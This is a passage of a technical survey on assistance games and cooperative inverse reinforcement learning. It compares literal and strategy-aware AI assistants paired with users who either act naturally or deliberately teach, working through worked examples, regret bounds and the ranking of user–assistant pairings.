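# Strategic users of AI assistants: does modelling their strategy improve the assistant?

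## Strategic users and assistants that learn from them

Many AI systems learn what people want from what they do. Recommender systems learn from clicks and ratings, and robots learn from demonstrations. These systems have to interpret each action, which becomes harder once the person knows the system is learning. Suppose a video service shows a viewer a comedy clip and asks whether she liked it. She liked it somewhat, but she mostly wants documentaries and expects a "yes" to bring her much more comedy, so she answers "no".

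A system that assumes her answer is sincere draws a false conclusion about the clip. One that accounts for her reasons might do better, but it might also mistake another viewer's sincere "no" for a strategic one. Researchers study when accounting for users' reasons helps and when it hurts.

The viewer resembles one in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a theoretical work on recommendation platforms. A naive user in that paper clicks on exactly the items she likes, while a strategic user skips some comedy videos she would enjoy, because they are outliers in her taste and a click would distort what she sees next. In this example, skipping them leaves both her and the platform better off. A user can also have good reason to do the opposite. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) describes a user who says "yes" to a poor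 item because she foresees that the system will then turn to better items nearby. People also behave strategically in practice, and *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) points to published tutorials on how to "train" one's social media feed.

Standard methods do not account for users' strategic behaviour. Çelikok (2018) observed in *Theory of mind based models in human-AI interaction* that they often treat human feedback as samples from an unknown but fixed probability distribution.

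### Users, assistants and goals

The *user* is the person the system serves, and the *assistant* is the system, whether a robot, a recommender or a program that helps write code. The *goal*, written θ in formulas, is what the user wants. She knows it, but the assistant does not. A goal can be a recipe or a taste in films. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding task, where the goal can be the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

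A *literal user* acts as if the assistant learned nothing from her actions. A *strategic user* chooses her actions partly for their effect on what the assistant learns and does next. "Strategic" does not imply bad faith here, since users often act this way to help the assistant learn their preferences correctly.

A *literal assistant* infers the goal by assuming that its user is literal, and a *strategy-aware assistant* infers it by assuming that its user is strategic. The labels describe only what the assistant assumes about people, so a literal assistant may still be an excellent planner.

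Different papers use different names for these four roles. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring what someone is after from behaviour assumed to be near-optimal. Its literal user is an expert who demonstrates a task as though no robot were there. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) borrows from the study of teaching and of language. In it, a "pedagogic" human picks informative actions, and a "pragmatic" robot interprets them as a listener interprets a speaker trying to make a point. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses "pedagogic" for both the human and the robot. The most recent names come from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026).

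| Work | Literal user | Strategic user | Literal assistant | Strategy-aware assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | demonstration by expert | best responder | IRL robot | no separate name |
| Fisac and colleagues | expert who disregards the robot's inferences | pedagogic human | robot that reasons literally | pragmatic robot |
| Peltola and colleagues | naive teacher | planning teacher | teaching-unaware learner | teaching-aware learner |
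| Milli and Dragan | literal human | pedagogic human | literal robot | pedagogic robot |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | solipsistic human | pedagogic human | naïve robot learner | pragmatic robot helper |

"Naive" is the word to watch: it describes the user in one row and the robot in another.

### How an action becomes evidence

Both kinds of assistant learn by Bayes' rule. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal. When the user acts, it multiplies each goal's probability by the chance that a user with that goal would have acted this way, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For an action a:

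P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) × P(θ′)

where the sum runs over all possible goals θ′. The term P(a | θ) is the assistant's model of the user. The literal and the strategy-aware assistant can share the same starting beliefs, see the same action and apply the same rule, and still reach different conclusions, because they fill in this one term differently.

To fill it in, most of the work in this field uses *noisily rational choice*, a rule from psychology and econometrics that also goes by the names Boltzmann and softmax. The user usually takes good actions and occasionally takes bad ones, and the worse an action is, the rarer it is:

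P(a | θ) = exp(β × Q(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′; θ))

Here Q(a; θ) is the value of action a to a user with goal θ, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β sets how strongly she favours better actions. At β = 0 she is equally likely to choose any action. If one of two actions is better by one unit of value, she chooses it about 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. In the limit as β grows, she always chooses the best action, or chooses evenly among the best if several tie.

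The same formula applies to both kinds of user, but with a different value Q. For a literal user, Q is what the action achieves when she works alone, while for a strategic user it also includes what the assistant will do after seeing the action. Fisac and colleagues stress that their pedagogic human teaches only because she wants the meal cooked and a better-informed robot is better at cooking it.

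### The grass and the pavement

Milli and Dragan illustrate the difference with a robot that knows it may always walk on the pavement but has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. A human shows it a route. If the grass is allowed, the routes across the grass and along the pavement are equally good.

Put the starting probability that the grass is allowed at 1/2. A literal user who may walk on the grass has no reason to prefer either route, so she takes the pavement half the time. If the grass is forbidden she always takes it. Now the assistant sees her on the pavement. For the literal assistant, the probability that the grass is forbidden becomes

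(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

A strategic user anticipates that walking along the pavement would leave the literal assistant with only a 1/3 belief that the grass is allowed, while walking across the grass would make it certain. So she walks on the grass whenever it is allowed. A strategy-aware assistant expects this, so it assigns zero probability to her taking the pavement if the grass is allowed. When it sees her on the pavement, its belief that the grass is forbidden rises to 1.

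Each assistant draws the right inference from the user it expects, but with the other user the strategy-aware assistant infers too much and the literal one too little. When a literal user is allowed on the grass but happens to take the pavement, the strategy-aware assistant becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. It makes this mistake one time in three when a literal user takes the pavement. A strategic user takes the pavement because the grass is forbidden, so her choice should be conclusive, but the literal assistant still assigns a probability of 1/3 to the grass being allowed.

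| | Literal assistant | Strategy-aware assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal user** takes the pavement | Belief in "forbidden" is 2/3, which is correct | Belief is 1, though the grass is allowed in a third of such cases |
| **Strategic user** takes the pavement | Belief in "forbidden" is 2/3, though the grass is forbidden in every such case | Belief is 1, which is correct |

Most of the research compares some or all of these four pairings. In two of them the assistant's model fits the user, and in the other two the assistant assumes the wrong kind of user, which is called *misspecification*. Milli and Dragan prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the four pairings always rank in the same order of payoff. Peltola and colleagues add a third kind of assistant, which uses a *mixture model* that divides its weight between the literal and strategic readings of an action.

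The literal assistant's shortfall looks mild in this example, because 2/3 still points the right way. It need not. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive the general formula for two goals and a literal user who makes no mistakes. If the true goal has starting probability b and k equally good best actions, and the other goal has m best actions that include all of those k, then one such action lifts the literal assistant's belief in the true goal to

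m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b))

and no higher. The grass example has k = 1, m = 2 and b = 1/2, which gives 2/3 again. But let the assistant start out fairly confident that the grass is allowed, so that "forbidden" has a probability of only 1/4. The user then keeps to the pavement and the belief in "forbidden" rises to 0.4, so the assistant still thinks that the grass is probably fine. And when both goals have the same set of best actions, it learns nothing at all.

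The literal assistant improves over time more than the formula suggests, at least where the user can repeat herself. Starting from even odds, its belief rises to 2/3 after one walk along the pavement, 4/5 after two and 8/9 after three. Mistaken certainty is harder to correct, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, whatever the user does next. This is one practical reason to give the strategy-aware assistant a finite β, so that it allows for the user's slips and its belief stays just below 1.

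### Assistance games

The grass example has only one lesson in it. The usual framework for longer interactions is the *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. (A closely related model from 2014, the "hidden-goal MDP", treats the user as part of the assistant's environment, and so cannot represent her reasons to teach.) An assistance game is a model in which user and assistant share one reward but only the user knows the goal. It consists of

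- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible goals θ, and a reward R that depends on the state, both actions and the goal;
- a probability distribution over the first state and the goal, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

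Play begins when chance draws a first state and a goal. The user sees the goal. At every step both players act, each sees what the other did, both receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. In some versions the players move together and in others they take turns. If π_H is the user's rule for choosing actions and π_A the assistant's, the pair earns on average

J(π_H, π_A) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_t, x_t; θ) ]

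where s_t is the state at step t, a_t the user's action and x_t the assistant's. Nothing in the definition mentions teaching or learning. The user has a reason to teach, and the assistant a reason to learn, only because both raise the reward that they share. A user's action therefore does two jobs at once, and Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, place the core of the problem in the tension between them: the action that earns most now may be a poor signal, and a clear signal may cost something.

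The framework also defines the two assistants exactly. A *best response* to a user is the assistant's rule that maximizes J while the user's rule stays fixed. The literal assistant uses a best response to the literal user, and the strategy-aware assistant uses a best response to the strategic user.

In an assistance game, the players share the same interests, and the assistant falls short only because it lacks information. Interests conflict when the system or another user has different goals, as an employee and an employer may, and someone may then act strategically to mislead.

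### Measures of performance

*Shared reward* is the most direct measure. Peltola and colleagues add up the relevance of every item the system picks, so a system that finds good items early scores well. A second measure is the *accuracy of the inferred goal*. Milli and Dragan count how often the robot assigns the highest probability to the true goal.

*Regret* is the shortfall from the best possible reward, so it depends on what counts as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the robot with one that knows the goal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the user and assistant with the best pair of fixed rules in hindsight, under which the assistant still sees only the user's actions. The second comparison is fairer when the user has limited means of expression. With two buttons and three goals, for example, no assistant can always tell from one press what the user wants.

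The result can depend on the choice of measure. In the grass example, with even starting odds, the two assistants are equally accurate with either kind of user, since both guess "forbidden" after the pavement and "allowed" after the grass. They can differ when they act on how sure they are. Suppose the assistant can later take a shortcut across the grass, which gains 1 point if the grass is allowed and loses 10 if it is not. It can ask the user first, for a penalty of 0.1 points. After seeing her on the pavement, the literal assistant asks and the strategy-aware one stays off the grass. On average, asking gains a net 0.23 points if the user is literal and loses 0.1 if she is strategic. If the penalty for asking were more than a third of a point, the literal assistant would not ask either, and the two would behave identically.

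Measures can diverge in larger problems too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues scored a simulated robot by its regret and by two distances between the inferred and the true goal, and found relatively little correlation among the three measures.

### Four levels of user model

Literal and strategic users are two points on a longer scale. In *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019) sort user models by how much agency they attribute to the user. At level 1, the designer fixes the user's behaviour and the system does not adjust its model to the individual. At level 2, the system learns the user's tastes from her reactions, and she only reacts. Most recommendation methods are at this level. At level 3, the user plans, but she assumes the system is stationary. At level 4, she plans knowing that the system adapts to her.

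In 2019, Çelikok and colleagues put inverse reinforcement learning at level 3. An assistant at this level can model its user as making elaborate plans and still be literal, as long as those plans don't take the assistant's learning into account. Only level 4 describes the viewer who says "no" to a clip she likes. They placed most existing work at levels 1 and 2, and argued that the right level depends on the application.

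At level 4, unlike the lower levels, the assistant's model of the user has to contain the user's model of the assistant. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's numbering, human 0 ignores the robot, robot 1 expects human 0, human 2 anticipates robot 1, and robot 3 expects human 2. The strategic user, human 2, is therefore teaching a literal assistant, robot 1, even though the assistant that interprets her, robot 3, is strategy-aware. Peltola and colleagues stop at the same point, as do Milli and Dragan. Fisac and colleagues instead look for a fixed point, where another round of reasoning would change neither how the user acts nor how the assistant interprets her.

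## Theory: the gain when user and assistant reason about each other

### Demonstrations that teach

A person who works alone should take the best action available to her. In an assistance game, that same action can be a mistake, because it also affects what the assistant does next, and the assistant may be able to do far more than she can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with an example about office supplies.

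A user and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot at first considers every value of θ equally likely. The user first makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. The robot watches her and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

A literal user makes two staples if θ is below 1/2, two paperclips if it is above 1/2, and one of each if it is exactly 1/2. The literal robot interprets her choice by this rule. If it sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 1/2. Its best move is to act on the average of that range, 1/4, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of both.

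Now suppose that θ is 0.49. If the user makes two staples, she earns 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 points and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1 point herself, but the robot's mixed batch adds 50, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 points on her own work and gains 4.1 on the robot's. For a user who slightly prefers staples, the trade pays as long as

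51 ≥ 92 × (1 − θ), which means θ ≥ 41/92, or about 0.45.

By symmetry, making one of each is the best choice for a user who slightly prefers paperclips, up to a preference of 51/92, or about 0.55. The strategic user therefore makes one of each for about 11% of all possible goals, while the literal user does so for only one goal.

Averaged over all values of θ, the gain is small. The pair's expected total rises from 69 to about 69.3, because most users have a clear preference and lose nothing by acting on it. The whole gain comes from the user, since the robot's behaviour does not change. A strategy-aware robot that sees one of each infers that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55, but the average of that range is still 1/2, so it makes the same mixed batch. An assistant that models the user's strategy therefore earns exactly as much as one that does not.

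Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a larger effect in a simulation of robot navigation. A simulated user steers a robot around a grid where some areas are worth more than others, and the robot must then navigate on its own from a random cell. A user who ignores the robot's learning steers straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. A user who wants to teach visits both valuable areas, and the robot's estimate of what each part of the grid is worth becomes much more accurate.

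To generate such demonstrations, they had the simulated user choose the path τ with the highest score on

φ(τ) · θ − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) lists how much of each feature of the grid the path passes through, and φ_θ lists the amounts the robot would expect on average from someone with goal θ. The first term is the reward the path earns. The second, weighted by η, is a penalty for giving the robot a misleading impression. Across 500 random goals, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot did better after these demonstrations than after the expert's. The robot was literal in both conditions, so this gain also came from the user alone.

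A follow-up simulation varied how accurate the robot expected its user to be, and teaching worked best at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfection also has trouble, because many goals share the same perfect path and the user can't show the robot which one they mean.

### Planning for both sides at once

Once the user adapts to the assistant, the assistant has reason to adapt to her in turn. The best result comes from choosing their decision rules jointly, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to do this in principle. They imagine a coordinator who doesn't know the user's goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the user a rule covering every possible goal, such as "if you want soup, do this; if you want a sandwich, do that". This turns the two-player problem into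 a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard type of problem in which a single agent plans without seeing the full state of the world. The assistant then needs to track only the state and its current belief about the goal.

A drawback of this method is that the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. If the user has A_H possible actions, the assistant has A_R, and there are N goals, the coordinator chooses among A_H^N × A_R options at every step. In a kitchen with three ingredients, where each cook can also do nothing, four recipes give 4⁴ × 4 = 1,024 options and six recipes give 16,384. The method also assumes that the user never makes a mistake.

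Fisac and colleagues dropped that second assumption and let the user be noisily rational. This makes the problem circular. The user's choice depends on the value Q of each action, which is the reward now plus γ times the expected value later. That later value depends on what the assistant will believe after interpreting her choice, and its interpretation depends on how she chooses.

They solve the problem backwards from the last step, where the value is just the reward because nothing follows. At each earlier step, they look for a fixed point between the user's choices and the assistant's interpretations.

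In their cooking example, the user wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A literal robot fails to work out what she wants, while a strategy-aware robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and switches to soup. The user acts the same way with both robots, so the entire gain comes from the assistant, unlike in the office-supplies example.

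With four recipes and a robot that starts with no idea which one the user wants, Fisac and colleagues calculated how often each matched pair cooks the right meal:

| Pair | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal user, literal assistant | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Strategic user, strategy-aware assistant | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The gain is small when the user chooses almost at random and large when she is fairly accurate. But both the user and the assistant change between the rows, so the figures do not show how much each contributes to the gain.

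Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to compute the best pair. A complete plan for the assistant specifies how it will respond to anything the user might do. The user knows her own goal, so for each goal a program can work out how much each action would be worth to her under that plan, and therefore which one she would take. The program doesn't have to list her possible rules, and because the plan stays fixed while it computes her response, it doesn't have to search for a fixed point. It scores each plan this way and keeps the one that does best on average over the goals. The number of options per step falls from A_H^N × A_R to A_R, which is 4 in the kitchen above.

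In a simpler kitchen with two ingredients, the older method took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and ran out of memory with four. The new method took 0.16 seconds with four recipes and 0.31 seconds with six. It also works for any user whose choices depend on the value of her actions, including noisily rational users.

Being able to solve larger problems let Malik and colleagues examine how the best pairs behave. In one case the user wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot starts with the meat. A literal user who wants soup may pick any of the three ingredients, and if she picks bread, the robot still can't tell which meal she wants. The strategic user picks tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but it doesn't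 slow the pair down, because two cooks who each make one item per turn need two turns to make a three-item sandwich anyway. Across the cooking problems with three ingredients, the best strategic pair always made the right meal, while the literal pair failed up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues also found that a strategic user who made no mistakes got the right meal every time even from a robot that expected an error-free literal user. She got it about 75% of the time from a robot that expected an error-prone literal user. So an assistant that expects a literal user can be good enough for a strategic one, depending on the details of its user model.

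Two difficulties remain. The first is that solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method, and the faster update does not change that. The second is that the user and the assistant may adopt different conventions. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a user has a red and a blue button, and a robot can fetch a red or a blue object. "Red for red, blue for blue" is a fixed point, but so is the reverse, and the calculation does not favour either. People tend to settle on the more obvious convention, so an assistant that has computed the other one will bring the wrong object every time.

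### A chain of four players

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid both difficulties in a limited class of games. They start from a user who ignores the robot and reason a few steps from there, instead of searching for a fixed point. They illustrate the steps with a block-building task.

A user and a robot take turns to build a shape from four blocks, and the robot does not know which of two shapes she wants. The first block gives nothing away, since either shape can start with it. The robot puts the second block on top of the first. Two blocks are left, one for the user and then one for the robot. Goal 1 needs both at the side. Goal 2 needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns the pair a point and each wrong one costs a point:

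| User's block, then robot's block | Reward under goal 1 | Reward under goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

*Human 0* acts as if she were alone. Under goal 1 she puts her block at the side. Under goal 2 both places are equally good, so she picks each half the time.

*Robot 1* expects human 0. If it sees a block on top, it concludes that she has goal 2. If it sees a block at the side, it becomes more confident in goal 1, but only up to a limit. Let b be its starting belief in goal 1. One action is best under goal 1 and two are best under goal 2, so by the general formula for literal assistants its new belief cannot exceed

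2b / (1 + b)

If robot 1 believes with probability p that the goal is goal 1, its expected score is 2p points for placing its own block at the side and 2(1 − p) for placing it on top. It therefore chooses the side only if p is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3.

Suppose b is 0.2 and the user has goal 1. If she puts her block at the side, the robot's belief in goal 1 rises to 1/3, and it puts the last block on top, which completes the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top, the robot's belief in goal 2 rises to 1, and it puts the last block at the side, which completes the same wrong shape. Nothing she can do gets her the shape she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot "incorrigible" in the short term, because its user cannot correct it in time. Greater accuracy wouldn't help her, because the limit already assumes a user who makes no mistakes.

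*Human 2* anticipates robot 1's response, and here the chain nearly breaks. If robot 1 always takes its best action, then at b = 0.2 both of her options earn 0 under goal 1 and both earn 2 under goal 2. She has no reason to prefer either, so her choice would tell a listener nothing. The solution is to have her imagine a robot 1 that is itself only noisily rational. If that robot has a β of 1, it will follow a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. Her options are then worth:

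| | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Goal 2 | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Now she prefers the side under goal 1 and the top under goal 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect on the grid, where the user had room to teach because the robot allowed for some error by the user. In this case, she is the one allowing for error by the robot.

*Robot 3* expects the human to act like human 2. Whatever it believed at the start, it becomes certain of goal 1 when it sees a block at the side and of goal 2 when it sees one on top, so it completes the right shape in both cases.

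The expected rewards follow from the first table. At b = 0.2, robot 1 always ends up building the shape for goal 2, so the pair earns 2 points if that is the goal and 0 otherwise, an average of 2(1 − b) = 1.6. Human 2 and robot 3 earn 2 points every time. If b is above 1/3, robot 1 responds to a side block with a side block. This is right under goal 1 but wrong for a literal user with goal 2 who happened to choose the side, so the literal pair averages 1 + b.

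| Starting belief in goal 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 0 and robot 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Human 2 and robot 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The gain is largest at b = 1/3, where robot 1 is undecided about what to do after a side block, and it shrinks as the robot's starting belief approaches certainty in either direction.

The example has a weakness as an illustration of inference, because robot 3, when paired with human 2, puts its block at the side under both goals. A robot that ignored her and always built at the side would also earn 2 points with a user who knew it would do this. She benefits from being able to rely on the robot's next move, and in this small task the robot can be reliable without learning anything about her goal.

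### When signalling is free

The chain could go on, with a human 4 who anticipates robot 3 and so forth. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in some games it can stop at robot 3 without any loss. Their theorem has two conditions:

- For every goal, the actions that human 2 considers best are best under no other goal, so any of them identifies the goal.
- Each of these actions, followed by the robot's best response, earns as much as the pair could have earned if the robot had known the goal from the start.

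The second condition is called zero-cost pedagogy. The first condition ensures that a perfectly rational user's action reveals her goal, so robot 3 then acts as if someone had told it the goal. The second ensures that she loses no reward by revealing it. The pair therefore earns as much as a fully informed pair would, which is the most any pair of rules can earn. Since both players receive the same reward, neither can gain by switching to another rule.

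The blocks example meets both conditions. Side then side earns the maximum of 2 points under goal 1, and top then side earns the same under goal 2. The office supplies example does not, because the user with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 points to send her signal. The user also has only three actions for infinitely many possible values of θ, and the first condition can hold only if she has at least as many actions as there are possible goals. This requirement rules out many real tasks, at least within a single step.

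Where the conditions hold, the calculation takes little compute. The number of operations grows with the product of the numbers of goals, user actions and robot actions, about as fast as for a robot that already knows the goal. The procedure checks the conditions as it runs and reports failure if they do not hold. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work the games in which the same action is best for several goals and so only partly narrows down which one the user has.

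The theorem describes a user in the limit of perfect rationality, and the distance from that limit matters. In the block example with b = 0.2, their formulas give the following beliefs in goal 1 for a robot 3 that sees a side block and knows its user's β:

| User's β | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 3's belief in goal 1 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The robot still builds the wrong shape for a user with goal 1 when her β is 1, and only just builds the right one when her β is 3. A user with a β of 3 is already fairly careful, since she picks the better of two actions 95% of the time when they differ by one point. If she imagines a more accurate robot 1, with a β of 10 instead of 1, her preference for the informative action shrinks to about 0.0025 points, and she would need a β of around 1,800 to choose that action 99% of the time.

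The result also requires both players to know the robot's starting belief, because human 2 has to predict what robot 1 will conclude. The example has only two goals and leaves out unhelpful actions, such as putting a block far from the others. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by computation, without human participants, so it is still open whether people would hit on the convention "side means goal 1". Their reason for thinking people would is that a user with goal 1 would put her block at the side even if she were alone, which makes it the obvious signal.

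### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

So far, both players have worked out their rules before the game starts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask whether a user and an assistant can instead arrive at good rules by playing the same game repeatedly. In their model, the user has a new goal in every round, such as the kind of music she wants that day. She sees the goal and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both then see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

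They measure regret over T rounds against the best fixed pair of rules, but scale that pair's total by a fraction α:

regret = α × (total for the best fixed pair) − (total for the actual pair)

If this regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero, so in the long run the pair earns at least a fraction α of the best possible total. The algorithms achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

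The missing 37% comes from limits on computation. Suppose the user has k buttons and the assistant can play many playlists, each of which suits some of her moods. Each button can start only one playlist, so the best pair of rules uses the k playlists that together suit the most moods. Finding these playlists is called the maximum coverage problem. A simple method picks the playlist that suits the most moods, then the one that adds the most new moods, and so on. Each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible selection, so after k picks the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is always less than 1/e. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard, so almost all computer scientists expect that no efficient method can do it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that any efficient learning algorithm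 with a better guarantee for assistance games would also beat this limit for coverage.

This limit concerns the worst case in large games. A game with three goals, two buttons and three responses has only 2³ × 3² = 72 pairs of rules, so a computer can try them all. A game with 20 goals, five buttons and ten responses has about 10¹⁹ pairs.

The two players learn faster if they agree on a code in advance. With no prior agreement, their regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round falls roughly as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. With a shared code, the regret grows roughly as T^(1/2), and halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds. The code lets the user spell out a new rule in a short sequence of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to find it by trial and error. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can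 improve on T^(1/2).

These rates are a poor guide to how soon a real pair would do well. The bounds also grow with the number of actions. If the unstated constant in the T^(3/4) bound were 1, a game with five user actions and ten responses would need more than a trillion rounds before the bound guaranteed anything. Actual performance may be much better than the bound, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that its dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

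Their most relevant result for the choice between the two assistants is how little the assistant has to know. In the version without a shared code, the user follows a program that plans for both players. She plays her half of the plan and changes it only rarely. The assistant keeps one ordinary learning routine for each of her possible actions. When she presses a given button, the routine for that button picks a response, observes the reward, and shifts towards responses that have paid off. The total regret is at most the sum of

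- the regret of the user's planning program, if the assistant followed its half of the plan perfectly;
- the cost to the assistant of relearning each time she changes her rule;
- a small term for the chance that she changes it more often than expected.

The assistant needs only its set of possible responses and the rewards it receives, and it can use any standard learning algorithm that adapts well to change. It has no model of the user, so it is neither literal nor strategy-aware, and only the user acts strategically.

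This result does not carry over directly to the robots in the earlier examples. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let their assistant see the reward after every round, while the robot with the blocks has only the user's behaviour to act on and gets one attempt. The proof also assumes that the user carries out the planning program, which no person would do by hand. It does not cover a user who merely tries to be consistent.

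The guarantee also fails if the user's goals depend on what happened in earlier rounds, as they might for a listener whose taste changes with what she hears. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this with an opponent who picks each goal after studying the players' past behaviour. With three goals and two buttons, the opponent can always find a goal that the players will get right at most half the time, while the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight gets at least two thirds right. The players therefore fall short by at least a sixth of a point per round, however many rounds they play. The paper also does not cover long interactions in which the user keeps the same goal throughout, as in the cooking and block-building examples, and lists them as an extension for future work.

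## Theory: the cost of assuming the wrong kind of user

All the gains described so far occurred when the assistant made the right assumption about its user. Designers can't count on this, because some users try to teach the assistant while others just do the task, and the assistant often has to interpret an action before it can tell which kind of user it has. Milli and Dragan asked which assumption is safer when the assistant can't yet tell.

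### The ranking of the four pairings

Their answer holds for every game in which user and assistant share the payoff. Write U(strategic, literal) for the average payoff of a strategic user with a literal assistant, naming the user first, and shorten "strategy-aware" to "aware". Then

U(strategic, aware) ≥ U(strategic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, aware)

The proof needs one sentence for each inequality:

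- The strategy-aware assistant is a best response to the strategic user, so no other assistant earns more with her.
- The strategic user has adapted to the literal assistant, and she could have gone on acting literally, so she does at least as well with it as a literal user does.
- The literal assistant is a best response to the literal user, so no other assistant earns more with her.

The proof holds whether the payoff is reward or the accuracy of the inferred goal. The user doesn't have to be rational, as long as her strategy does no worse with the literal assistant than literal behaviour would. The proof also covers an assistant that has to choose between two neighbouring levels of a longer chain of reasoning.

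The version of the grass example with the later shortcut illustrates this ranking. Taking the shortcut earns 1 point if the grass is allowed, and asking first loses 0.1 points. A strategic user walks on the grass half the time, and both assistants then take the shortcut. When she keeps to the pavement, the literal assistant asks needlessly and loses 0.1 points. A literal user walks on the grass only a quarter of the time. When she keeps to the pavement, the literal assistant asks and earns 0.23 points on average, while the strategy-aware assistant stays off the grass and earns nothing.

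| | Literal assistant | Strategy-aware assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic user** | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| **Literal user** | 0.425 | 0.25 |

The strategy-aware assistant has both the highest and the lowest payoff, and the literal assistant's two payoffs lie between them. The ranking guarantees this order in every such game, so the literal assistant's worst payoff is always better than the strategy-aware assistant's. Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be safer to use a literal robot.

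They also say the result shows that one kind of misspecification is worse than the other, because U(strategic, literal) is at least as large as U(literal, aware). That comparison changes the user as well as the assistant. Part of the difference, and sometimes all of it, arises because a strategic user is a better teacher. A designer chooses only the assistant, so the useful comparisons are the two that keep the user fixed.

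### A strategic user who does worse

The middle inequality assumes that a user who thinks about the assistant does no worse than one who doesn't. This can fail when the user's choices are noisy. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) studies a standard model of conversation in which speakers and listeners reason about each other in turn. It proves that the listener's step never lowers the average payoff but the speaker's step can, contrary to other researchers' conjecture that each round of reasoning improves communication.

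In an example with two goals and two buttons, a literal user presses the button that matches her goal 75% of the time, so after each press the literal assistant assigns probability 0.75 to the matching goal. In this model of conversation, the strategic user presses each button with probability proportional to b^α, where b is the probability the assistant would then assign to her goal and α measures how careful she is. If α is 1/2, her odds of pressing the right button are √0.75 to √0.25, so she presses it only 63% of the time, and the literal assistant guesses her goal correctly less often than the literal user's. At α = 1 both users press the right button equally often, and at α = 2 the strategic user presses it 90% of the time.

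Zaslavsky and colleagues found the same turning point at α = 1 in a broader class of cases. In a simulation with three meanings and three utterances, repeated reasoning lowered the average payoff at α = 0.9 and raised it at α = 1.2.

If the middle inequality fails, the literal assistant may no longer have the better worst case. The other two inequalities still hold, because they depend only on each assistant being a best response to the user it expects.

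### The break-even share

The ranking gives an order and no sizes. It is consistent with a strategy-aware assistant that gains a great deal with strategic users and loses almost nothing with literal ones, and equally with the reverse. A designer who cares about average performance needs both amounts:

gain = U(strategic, aware) − U(strategic, literal)

loss = U(literal, literal) − U(literal, aware)

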